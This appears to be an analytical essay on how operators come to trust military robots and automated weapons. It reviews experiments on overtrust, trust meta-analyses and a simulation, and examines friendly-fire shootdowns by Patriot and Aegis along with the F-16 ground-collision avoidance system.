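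A directive that Hegseth signed two days earlier applies this argument to defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials should accept test results from other services and give interim or conditional approval when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the department issued a corrected copy in November. Directive 3000.09 already exempts some of these defences from senior review because they protect bases against sudden attacks, target equipment and operate under an operator's supervision.

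The case for approving a robot quickly is stronger when it replaces a worse method. If divers miss 15% of mines in a channel, a search vehicle that finds about 20 mines without a miss has shown that it does better, because the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/20, or 15%. Holding it back until trials demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean relying on the divers for years. For an armed robot, the alternative may be not to fire at all, and a wrong target may be a passenger boat. The acceptable failure rate is then much lower, so the certifier needs the further trials that it could skip for the search vehicle.

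In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that a rapid update of Directive 3000.09 could put US service members, allies and partners at risk. He asked how the department would reduce that risk if it compressed testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Mass production strengthens his concern because, unlike 200 diving teams, 200 vehicles with the same software will share its flaws. An enemy who finds one flaw can use it against the whole fleet on the same day.

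Reusing earlier test results is reasonable only where the conditions match. If one service tested a drone defence system in a desert, the results do not show whether it works over a harbour, where birds, masts and radio traffic may confuse it. A certifier who saves time by accepting the desert report without checking for such differences is assuming that the system will work over the harbour, which testing was supposed to establish.

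Conditional approval can let forces use a system quickly while evidence is still being gathered, provided that someone collects the results and can withdraw permission. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this. But if nobody monitors a system, its conditional approval becomes permanent by default. The Senate bill would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that a fault one unit discovers could change the permission for every unit.

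## How operators come to trust a robot too much or too little: the experiments

A certifier approves a robot for use under certain conditions, but the operator still has to decide each day whether to use it. Most experiments on how people make that decision have tested students or members of the public, who had no military training and faced no real danger. Even so, the experiments show several ways in which people can come to trust a robot too much or too little, and continue to do so.

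### How belief, use and evidence affect one another

An operator's trust in a robot starts with what she believes before using it, which may come from training, other crews' stories or experience with other machines. She adjusts that belief when she first sees the robot succeed or fail. Her new belief affects whether she relies on the robot next time, and relying on it gives her another result to learn from. This cycle can bring her trust into line with the robot's record, as long as she keeps using the robot and can see how each mission turned out.

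Laboratory experiments often meet both conditions. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes one in which people judged whether items from a production line were faulty, with advice from an automated aid, and learned the right answer after each decision. People in such experiments are more willing to trust accurate aids than inaccurate ones. According to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026), a 2013 experiment by Desai and colleagues showed that operators match their trust to a robot's observed reliability within about 20 interactions, though how closely depends on how clear the feedback is.

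On real missions, either condition can fail. The invented route-clearing robot from earlier succeeds on 95% of missions in open ground and 70% in woodland, while a human team succeeds on 85% in both. Suppose an operator starts with the opinion she would have if she had watched the robot attempt ten missions and succeed on nine. She sends it only while her estimate of its success rate is at least 85%.

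In open ground, a single failure in the first three missions makes her stop using the robot. If it fails on the third, for example, she counts 11 successes out of 13, or 84.6%. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time has a 14% chance of failing at least once in three missions (1 − 0.95³). About one operator in seven would therefore stop using a robot that is better than the human team. An operator who stops sees no more missions, so she has no new evidence to correct her estimate.

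An operator who overrates the robot keeps sending it, so she has more chances to discover her mistake. In woodland, if the same operator saw every result, her estimate of the robot's success rate would typically fall below 85% after about four missions. But suppose nobody checks the road afterwards, and only one in ten of the bombs the robot misses goes off under a later vehicle. The robot then appears to fail on 3% of missions instead of 30%. After 100 missions she would put its success rate at about 96%, and her long experience would make her more confident in the wrong figure.

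*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) mentions a real case of disuse. An armed ground robot called SWORD went to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. They may well have been right not to use it, but without using it they could not have learned from experience if engineers had later fixed the fault.

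### When nobody reveals the right answer

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people cannot see whether a machine's advice was right. In the first experiment, 135 people acted as drone operators. On each of 12 trials, they saw eight images of places for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed with them. Its opinions were random, but participants did not know this. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

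When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right on 72.1% of trials, but after the robot disagreed, only 53.8% of their final answers were right. If their first answers were equally accurate on the trials where it disagreed, these figures imply that they abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. Their memory of the image gave them only a little protection from bad advice.

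Participants could hardly tell from the disagreements that the robot was guessing. Two observers who are each right 72% of the time, independently of each other, will disagree on about 40% of trials, or roughly 5 out of 12. The robot disagreed with participants on 6 out of 12, so a participant who assumed it was competent would have seen about as many disagreements as she expected. Following the robot was reasonable on that assumption, but she had no evidence that it was competent.

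In a second experiment with virtual robots, participants again reversed most of their identifications when the robot disagreed, so the same team replicated its main result. The effect of the robot's physical presence is less certain. Rezaei Khavas's review describes studies in which people trusted a physically present robot more than one on a screen, but Holbrook and colleagues found no such difference in how often people followed its advice. They also stress that the task did not model real military target identification. The experiments show how strongly advice can influence people who are unsure of their own answer, and why the operator in the woodland needs someone to check the road.

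### What the pooled studies show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into average effects. Hancock and colleagues published one on trust in robots in 2011. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to automation of all kinds, and *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock and other colleagues, 2021) updated the 2011 analysis.

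The 2011 analysis started from 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010. Ten of them supplied 69 correlations between trust and another factor, and 11 supplied 47 comparisons between experimental groups. The 2016 analysis drew 63 correlations from 16 studies and 164 comparisons from 30. A correlation (*r*) runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The group comparisons use *d* or the similar *g*, which measure the difference between two groups' average trust in standard deviations. If *d* is 0.71 and scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the more trusting group trusts the robot more than about 76% of the other group do. The table gives the 2021 figures as Kalluri reports them.

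| Factor | Robots, 2011 (*r*) | Robots, 2011 (*d*) | All automation, 2016 (*r*) | All automation, 2016 (*g*) | Robots, 2021 (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.48 | not given |
| Robot or automation | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.60 for performance, 0.45 for other attributes |
| Human | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.27 for ability, 0.22 for other characteristics |
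| Environment | 0.11 | 0.47 | too few studies | too few studies | 0.27 for the team, 0.17 for the task |

Robot performance had the strongest link with trust in the 2021 figures, as it did in 2011, when the correlation was 0.34. This is reassuring because trust that follows performance is closer to being well calibrated. But the 2011 group comparison for performance (*d* = 0.71) rested on only two studies. The 2011 figure for people's own characteristics also came from two studies, with effects of +0.01 and −0.88. The reported average of −0.02 is possible only if the first study received nearly all the weight. Hancock and colleagues warned that the small human effect might reflect a lack of research, and the larger human effects reported in 2016 and 2021 support that warning.

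The averages also don't show whether trust became better calibrated, since a positive effect means more trust whether or not the robot's performance justified it. In eight of the studies from 2011, robot attributes such as personality, humanlike form and closeness to the person raised trust by 0.47 standard deviations. If a bomb-disposal robot were made to look friendlier but cleared no more bombs, the resulting rise in trust would add to that average, even though its operators would be worse calibrated. Most of the studies also relied on a single questionnaire, so the averages are weak evidence of how much people relied on the robots.

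The human row also doesn't show the effect of training. Hancock and colleagues listed training, workload, operational experience and self-confidence among the subjects researchers had barely studied.

### Following a robot that has already failed

In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech reported an experiment that has become a standard example of overtrust in robots. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles, while for others it stopped and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot directed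 them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

In the main comparison, 13 people had seen the robot guide them efficiently and 13 had seen it take a roundabout route, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, slides by Alan Wagner, one of the researchers. All 26 followed it in the emergency. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reported that across all versions of the experiment, 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit.

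The robot's mistakes on the way to the meeting room did not stop people following it. Volunteers began to question its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot after it made mistakes. The researchers suggested that, under the time pressure of the emergency, people saw the robot as an authority figure.

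Other explanations are possible. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room could still point correctly to a fire exit, and in the main comparison it did point to an exit. Volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not put them in danger. The group that saw the robot make a mistake was also small. If one in five people would refuse to follow such a robot, there would still be about a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 13 would refuse.

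The finding that people tend to follow a robot whatever its earlier mistakes has been only partly replicated. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from Wagner's group, cites the 2016 study and one from 2020 as evidence for it, but both come from the group's own work. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated an earlier physical evacuation in virtual reality, following a preregistered plan. People's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust closely matched those in the real building. This supports the use of virtual buildings for such research, but the experiment did not compare robots that had erred with robots that had not.

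### Knowledge of AI and pressure of time

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. The sample was about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

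Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they made ten identifications under a time limit, with some or all of the aircraft's features hidden. In eight rounds out of nine, on average, they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. They were told either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that its testing and training were still under way.

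Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because beginners often overestimate how much they understand. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a score from 0 to 1. The estimated chance that someone would change their answer after AI advice was 20% at the lowest score, rose to 25% at intermediate scores and fell to 16% at the highest.

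The data support the rise in switching better than the size of the later fall. The published coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so for most of the sample the fitted curve links more knowledge with more switching. The curve falls to 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody had. At the highest scores people achieved, it gives about 19%, close to where it started. The decline may still be real, because the unadjusted averages also fall among people with higher scores. But a short course on AI could leave soldiers on the rising part of the curve.

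The experiment also cannot show who relied on AI appropriately, only who was more open to its influence. Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, whether or not the advice was correct. They assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so the advice was right about half the time. Respondents were hardly better than chance themselves, averaging 2.65 right answers out of 5 during practice beforehand. Switching more often would therefore have made almost no difference to accuracy.

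In the harder rounds, respondents had 7 seconds instead of 10 and saw less of the aircraft. Switching rose by about 3.5 percentage points after advice from AI and 4.1 after advice from a human analyst. Because time and visibility were reduced together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. The similar increases suggest that people rely more on any adviser, human or AI, when the task is harder.

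Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only 1.7 points, although a certifier's full report might persuade a trained crew more than one sentence persuaded survey respondents.

### Workload, training and repair

The most direct recent evidence on workload comes from the 2025 experiment with 17 Army aviators, who accepted more offers of automation when they were busy. Handing over a task then may be sensible, but a busy operator also has less time to check the machine's work, and checking supplies much of the evidence in the trust cycle. Suppose a robot makes 50 reports and 10% of them are wrong. An operator who checks every report will almost certainly find a mistake. If she has time to check only five, chosen at random, there is a better than even chance she will find none.

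Training could supply the evidence that operations leave out. If the woodland operator does 20 practice runs on a track with dummy bombs, and instructors count the bombs the robot missed, she will typically see 14 successes and 6 failures. Her estimate then falls from 90% to 77%, low enough for her to send the human team. The 100 invented missions, which had no such counts, raised her estimate to 96%. Most of the benefit comes from the counting, since 20 unchecked runs would mislead her as the missions did.

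Hancock and colleagues concluded that soldiers need training that encourages trust in specific robots. That would help a unit that leaves a good robot unused, but it would make things worse in the woodland. Training that teaches a robot's limits should raise trust in some conditions and lower it in others, but few experiments have tested whether it does. In the closest, Shaw's, students who learned each drone's accuracy and received feedback rated the drones more accurately, but their performance changed much less. Soldiers could therefore learn a robot's limits in a course and still send it into the wrong terrain.

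Trust repair is anything a robot or its makers do to win back trust after a failure. Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested early and late apologies on 319 people in their simulated evacuation. Wagner's slides appear to show that about 23% of people trusted the robot when the repair came right after the mistake, and 70% when it came at the moment of decision. Kalluri cites a 2023 study by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored people's view of the robot's trustworthiness after three failures.

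It may be right for trust to recover only partly. After three failures, an operator has good reason to trust the robot less unless something about it has changed. If engineers have fixed the fault, a few successful trial runs justify renewed trust better than an apology does. An apology can still help an operator who gave up on a good robot after one unlucky mission in open ground, because it may persuade her to try again. If a commander ordered a test with nobody following the robot, she would get the same evidence of how it performs without having to trust it first.

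### What a simulation can add

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many agents each follow set rules, so that researchers can observe the combined result. Kalluri's model, released in March 2026, simulates teams of humans and robots. Each simulated person has a trust score from 0 to 100, which rises when the robot succeeds and falls when it fails. Kalluri set each failure to count 1.5 times as much as a success. The robots' transparency and messages also affect trust. In the main scenarios, five people worked with five robots for about 33 simulated hours, and Kalluri ran each scenario 50 times.

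Kalluri compared the model with the 2021 meta-analysis. For four of eight factors, the model's correlation with trust fell inside the published margin of error. The correlation for robot reliability was 0.59 in the model and 0.60 in the meta-analysis, while the correlation for people's length of experience with robots was 0.06 in the model and 0.22 in the meta-analysis. The model also ranked the factors in roughly the right order. But part of this agreement comes from how Kalluri built the model. He took the extra weight on failures from the same meta-analysis and tuned the rate at which trust grows to fit it.

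The most striking result is that people trusted the worst robots most and the best robots least. The starting values explain much of it.

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at the start | Average trust reported | Tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 59 | 51% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61 | 51% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38 | 64% |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73 | 33% |
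| Optimal settings | 82% | 50 | 63 | 57% |

Kalluri set initial trust at 70 for the team with unreliable robots and at 20 for the team with the best robots. Trust then rose by about 3 points in the first team and 18 in the second, so it responded to performance, but too slowly to overcome the difference in starting points. If real units behaved this way, the stories soldiers hear before a robot arrives would affect their trust for weeks. That fits poorly with the experiment by Desai and colleagues that Kalluri cites, in which trust matched performance after about 20 interactions.

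It is also odd that trust in a robot with 40% reliability rose. If only successes and failures affected trust, and each failure counted 1.5 times as much as a success, the losses of trust at 30% reliability would be 3.5 times the gains (0.7 × 1.5 ÷ 0.3). In Kalluri's simulation, the losses were about half the gains. In the model, something besides the robots' successes must therefore be raising trust, and their messages are a likely cause. When Kalluri varied one factor at a time, the frequency of messages explained 20% of the variation in trust but only about 1% of the variation in task success.

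The rules of a simulation like this specify how soldiers react, so it cannot show how real soldiers will react. Its use is to show what those rules imply over a longer period than most experiments last, and which rules most need testing. The obvious test here would be to give two groups the same unreliable robot, have it report its status often to one group and rarely to the other, and compare how quickly each group stops relying on it.

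### Which findings hold for soldiers

Military evidence supports a few of these findings, mostly from small samples. The link between workload and reliance appeared among the Army aviators. The Fort Carson gunners gave low ratings to autonomous driving they had never used, which shows that people can form beliefs about a system before any contact with it. Results are mixed on whether experienced users notice differences in reliability. Fighter pilots did, but the aviators' use of automation barely changed with its reliability.

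The other main findings come from civilians. Robinette's volunteers were mostly students, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the general public, and Holbrook and colleagues' participants played the role of drone operators. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute because junior personnel would do this kind of identification and have no reason to do it differently from the public. That is plausible for a first encounter with an unfamiliar aid, but less so for a crew that has practised aircraft recognition for months and knows how the aid has performed.

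Nobody's life was at risk in these experiments, and the effect of real danger is hard to predict. In Shaw's experiment, people with more money at stake intervened more often in their autonomous partner's work. In the experiment in a smoke-filled building, a realistic emergency seems to have made people more willing to follow a faulty robot. Danger could make a soldier check the robot more carefully, or it could leave her no time to check and make her readily accept any instruction.

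Short experiments also measure prior beliefs and first encounters better than the rest of the cycle. Twelve trials with a random adviser, ten aircraft or one evacuation are too short to show whether people would have corrected their trust after a month. The Army's virtual exercise with 26 soldiers comes closer to a test, but the results published in 2025 do not show whether trained infantry also keep following a robot after they have seen it fail.

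## What the record of fielded systems shows

Trained crews have worked with highly automated weapons in real danger for decades. Inquiries into their mistakes provide evidence unavailable from short experiments on civilians. The best-documented cases come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the US Army came to use automatic mode. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, and the Army asked his laboratory to assess what went wrong in 2003.

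### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait, the second aircraft of a pair. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), its "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. IFF equipment answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked its switches in flight, but the RAF inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure of a kind that might not show in the cockpit.

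When the pilot began his descent, the aircraft's flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence. They launched, and the interceptor killed both men aboard instantly.

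Patriot's software worked as its engineers had programmed it. The error came from the classification criteria, which the engineers had drawn broadly to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The inquiry concluded that they should have fitted the criteria much more closely to the known threat from Iraq. The crew's IFF query was a weak check on the system's classification because a missing IFF reply was itself one of the criteria. A dead transponder would cause a friendly aircraft both to meet that criterion and to leave the crew's query unanswered.

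The crew's reliance on the label was also misplaced. The inquiry found that if they had held fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them, so the right choice depended on how likely a real missile was. The crew had little basis for judging that. Although fully trained, they had practised recognizing generic threats, not Iraqi ones, and had not practised recognizing false alarms.

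The crew also had few other sources to consult. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. No one had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF query that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine was making the decisions.

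Accounts differ on how much the machine decided. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's use of automatic mode. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The British summary is consistent with this account for the Tornado, since it describes the crew launching the missile. If so, requiring the crew to authorize the shot did not prevent the shootdown.

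### The F-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. Hawley writes that batteries kept their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two F-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports US Central Command's explanation of what happened next. One Patriot battery mistook an F-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The batteries and the command centre grew more confident as they heard each other's reports, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed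 one of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In Hawley's version, electromagnetic interference caused Patriot to track a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the ballistic missile and found the F-18 instead.

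The two accounts also differ on blame. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Both could be true if the Army did not follow the recommendation. Hawley thought the reprimand was undeserved and that the board had judged the officer with hindsight.

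The accounts point to different failures of trust. In Central Command's account, people at three posts treated agreement as confirmation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a track is 100 times more likely to be harmless than hostile, and that a battery is 20 times more likely to report a missile when there is one than when there isn't. After one report, the chance that the missile is real is about 17%. A second, independent report raises it to 80%. But if the second battery is prone to the same error for the same reason, or its crew expects a missile because they heard the first report, the chance stays close to 17%.

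In Hawley's account, the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it in the heat of the moment. An officer who didn't trust Patriot at all could have made the same mistake and shot down the same aircraft. The standby rule was supposed to add a human decision, but the command that put that decision into effect sounded like an order to prepare.

The public evidence is not enough to determine which account is right. Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators came to mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile. A Defense Science Board task force (2005), whose full report is classified, wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

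### How the Army came to trust automatic mode

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and in a nuclear war commanders would have tolerated mistakes. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley and his colleagues had advised against using automatic mode against aircraft, and when Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use it that way.

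The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's view. Iraq fired ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception, so crews switched Patriot to automatic. Hawley says the Army came home "very full of itself" about the system, although crews told of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army then assigned less experienced crews and trained them less. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing found that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the officers' skills at tracking aircraft.

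In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about this course, but he could not persuade the people in charge of the system and its training. He has an interest in seeing his warning proved right, but he wrote it 11 years before the shootdowns, and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about how the Army used Patriot. The Board found that the system's procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not the war they were fighting.

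In that war, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The board judged eight of these engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and no attacking missile caused damage or loss of life. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its 11 engagements hit friends, the rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Yet coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and less than 0.01% of them ended in a shootdown by Patriot. Because friendly aircraft so outnumbered missiles, even a tiny error rate per sortie could make mistakes a large share of the engagements.

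The overall figure combines results for two labels that crews might have learned to treat differently. Patriot labelled ten of its 11 targets as ballistic missiles and was right about nine of them. The one it labelled as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. Eleven cases are far too few to establish how reliable either label was. But the Army's confidence rested on Patriot's success against ballistic missiles in 1991, which was no evidence that its label for anti-radiation missiles deserved the same trust, and the crews lacked the resolution to trust one label more than the other.

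Hawley recommends building trust gradually from experience and keeping it specific to the situation. He also wants training to include hard cases, because the Army's own inquiry criticized its reliance on "rote drills". A crew that has only rehearsed the correct sequence of steps cannot tell when the machine is wrong. He says that an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

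People are poor at watching a machine that almost never needs them, and Hawley doubts that better training can fully correct this. The general in charge of Army air defence asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley does not conclude that armies should abandon automation, because a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm operators who insisted on checking each one.

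After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required them to get permission for each shot. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, so in Hawley's view the order removed Patriot from the fight. The order did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The batteries had gone from misuse to something close to disuse in under two weeks, although the Air Force had good reason to stop the shooting while nobody understood its cause.

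The Army later added more checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's labels. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not substantially longer, that operators still changed jobs before becoming proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not go as scripted.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships much as Patriot defends ground forces. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to find out how an organization affects its members' reliance on automation. Both systems can identify contacts automatically or leave identification to people. Both can pick out threats and leave the firing to a person, or fire by themselves unless someone stops them.

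The services nevertheless treated these similar machines differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and training reinforced it. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each radar track, even when Aegis could do it alone. A Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment may malfunction and put responsibility on the sailors. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's policies favoured the machine's decisions while the Navy's favoured human decisions, and that either approach can lead to disaster.

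Kahn and colleagues' Navy example is the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. They write that the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. An analyst interviewed by American Homefront Project (2025) put more of the blame on the display, saying that what people see on the screen "can sometimes be deceptive".

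Kahn and colleagues present this as harm from a bias against automation. Their own description does not support that, because the crew do not seem to have taken in what Aegis showed and then rejected it, and people can misread a machine even when they trust it completely.

The training manual is also doubtful evidence. It dates from 1991, three years after the airliner was shot down, so it cannot show how the crew of the *Vincennes* had learned to think. The Navy may even have written the manual's warnings because of what that crew did. The passage also requires sailors to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get a correct IFF reply, which is how the Patriot crew reasoned about the Tornado.

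A month after the study appeared, the Navy shot down one of its own aircraft. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was in the Red Sea with the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, under attack from the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. The cruiser fired at two F/A-18s coming in to land on the carrier. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's two aviators ejected before the interceptor struck, and both survived. The second interceptor passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

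The cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down at the time. Its data link with other ships and aircraft had also been dropping out. The crew had cut back their radar's coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before they fired. An early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble too. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew had taken no part in planning the previous day's air strikes on the Houthis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists this lack of joint training among the causes, along with sailors' failure to challenge one another's mistakes.

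People elsewhere in the group began to suspect the error before anyone acted on it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, and that word of possible friendly fire then spread for minutes, but no order followed. The Navy relieved the cruiser's captain in January 2025. Task & Purpose quotes its investigators as calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that action at several levels could have prevented it.

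The table separates faults in the equipment from people's mistakes in these four shootdowns, with both versions of the F-18's.

| Shootdown | Fault in the equipment | Mistake in using it |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Criteria too broad; aircraft's IFF dead | Crew accepted the label and did not wait |
| F-18, 2003, according to Central Command | Unexplained | Three posts took each other's errors as confirmation |
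| F-18, 2003, according to Hawley | False track from interference | Officer gave an order that made the launchers fire |
| Airliner, 1988 | None, according to Kahn and colleagues | Crew misreported what the system showed |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Ship's IFF and data link failing | Crew did not know of the IFF failure; captain fired on poor information |

Automation bias only partly explains the Tornado shootdown, because the crew that fired had so little evidence against the machine's label. The Tornado and *Gettysburg* cases resemble each other more than either resembles the other case from its own service. Both crews expected an attack, lacked a full picture of the airspace and did not know that a friendly aircraft might be unable to identify itself to them. The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that the encrypted IFF then in use performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was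 puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

The *Gettysburg* incident supports the more modest half of the study's conclusion, since a navy that favours human decisions still fired on its own aircraft. It weakens the other half, because the two services' policies do not seem to have produced distinct kinds of error. The comparison also cannot show which policy is safer, because the shootdowns happened in different wars over 36 years, with different numbers of friendly aircraft nearby, and the study does not report how often each system fired correctly or how often crews refused to fire. To test the effect of policy, the services could give similar crews the same simulated tracks, vary only the rules and training, and count how many friends and enemies each group engages.

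The Navy found that the IFF software problem affected other ships as well as cruisers, and said it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. Crews on those ships could have trusted their IFF for years because they had never noticed it misleading them.

### A system that takes the controls

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16, a US fighter jet, does not require anyone to make a decision within a minute. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have passed out, lost their bearings or fixed their attention on a target. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Weber was writing for the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the system.

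Defence Blog's *Lockheed Martin's GCAS technology saved 10 pilots and 9 F-16 fighters* repeats the manufacturer's description of how GCAS works. The system compares the aircraft's position, speed and direction with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, at the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot does not have to act but can override the system.

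According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force began fitting the system to its newer F-16s in September 2014. That November and December, two F-16 pilots died in separate crashes of the kind it was designed to prevent. The system had saved two other pilots within four months of its introduction.

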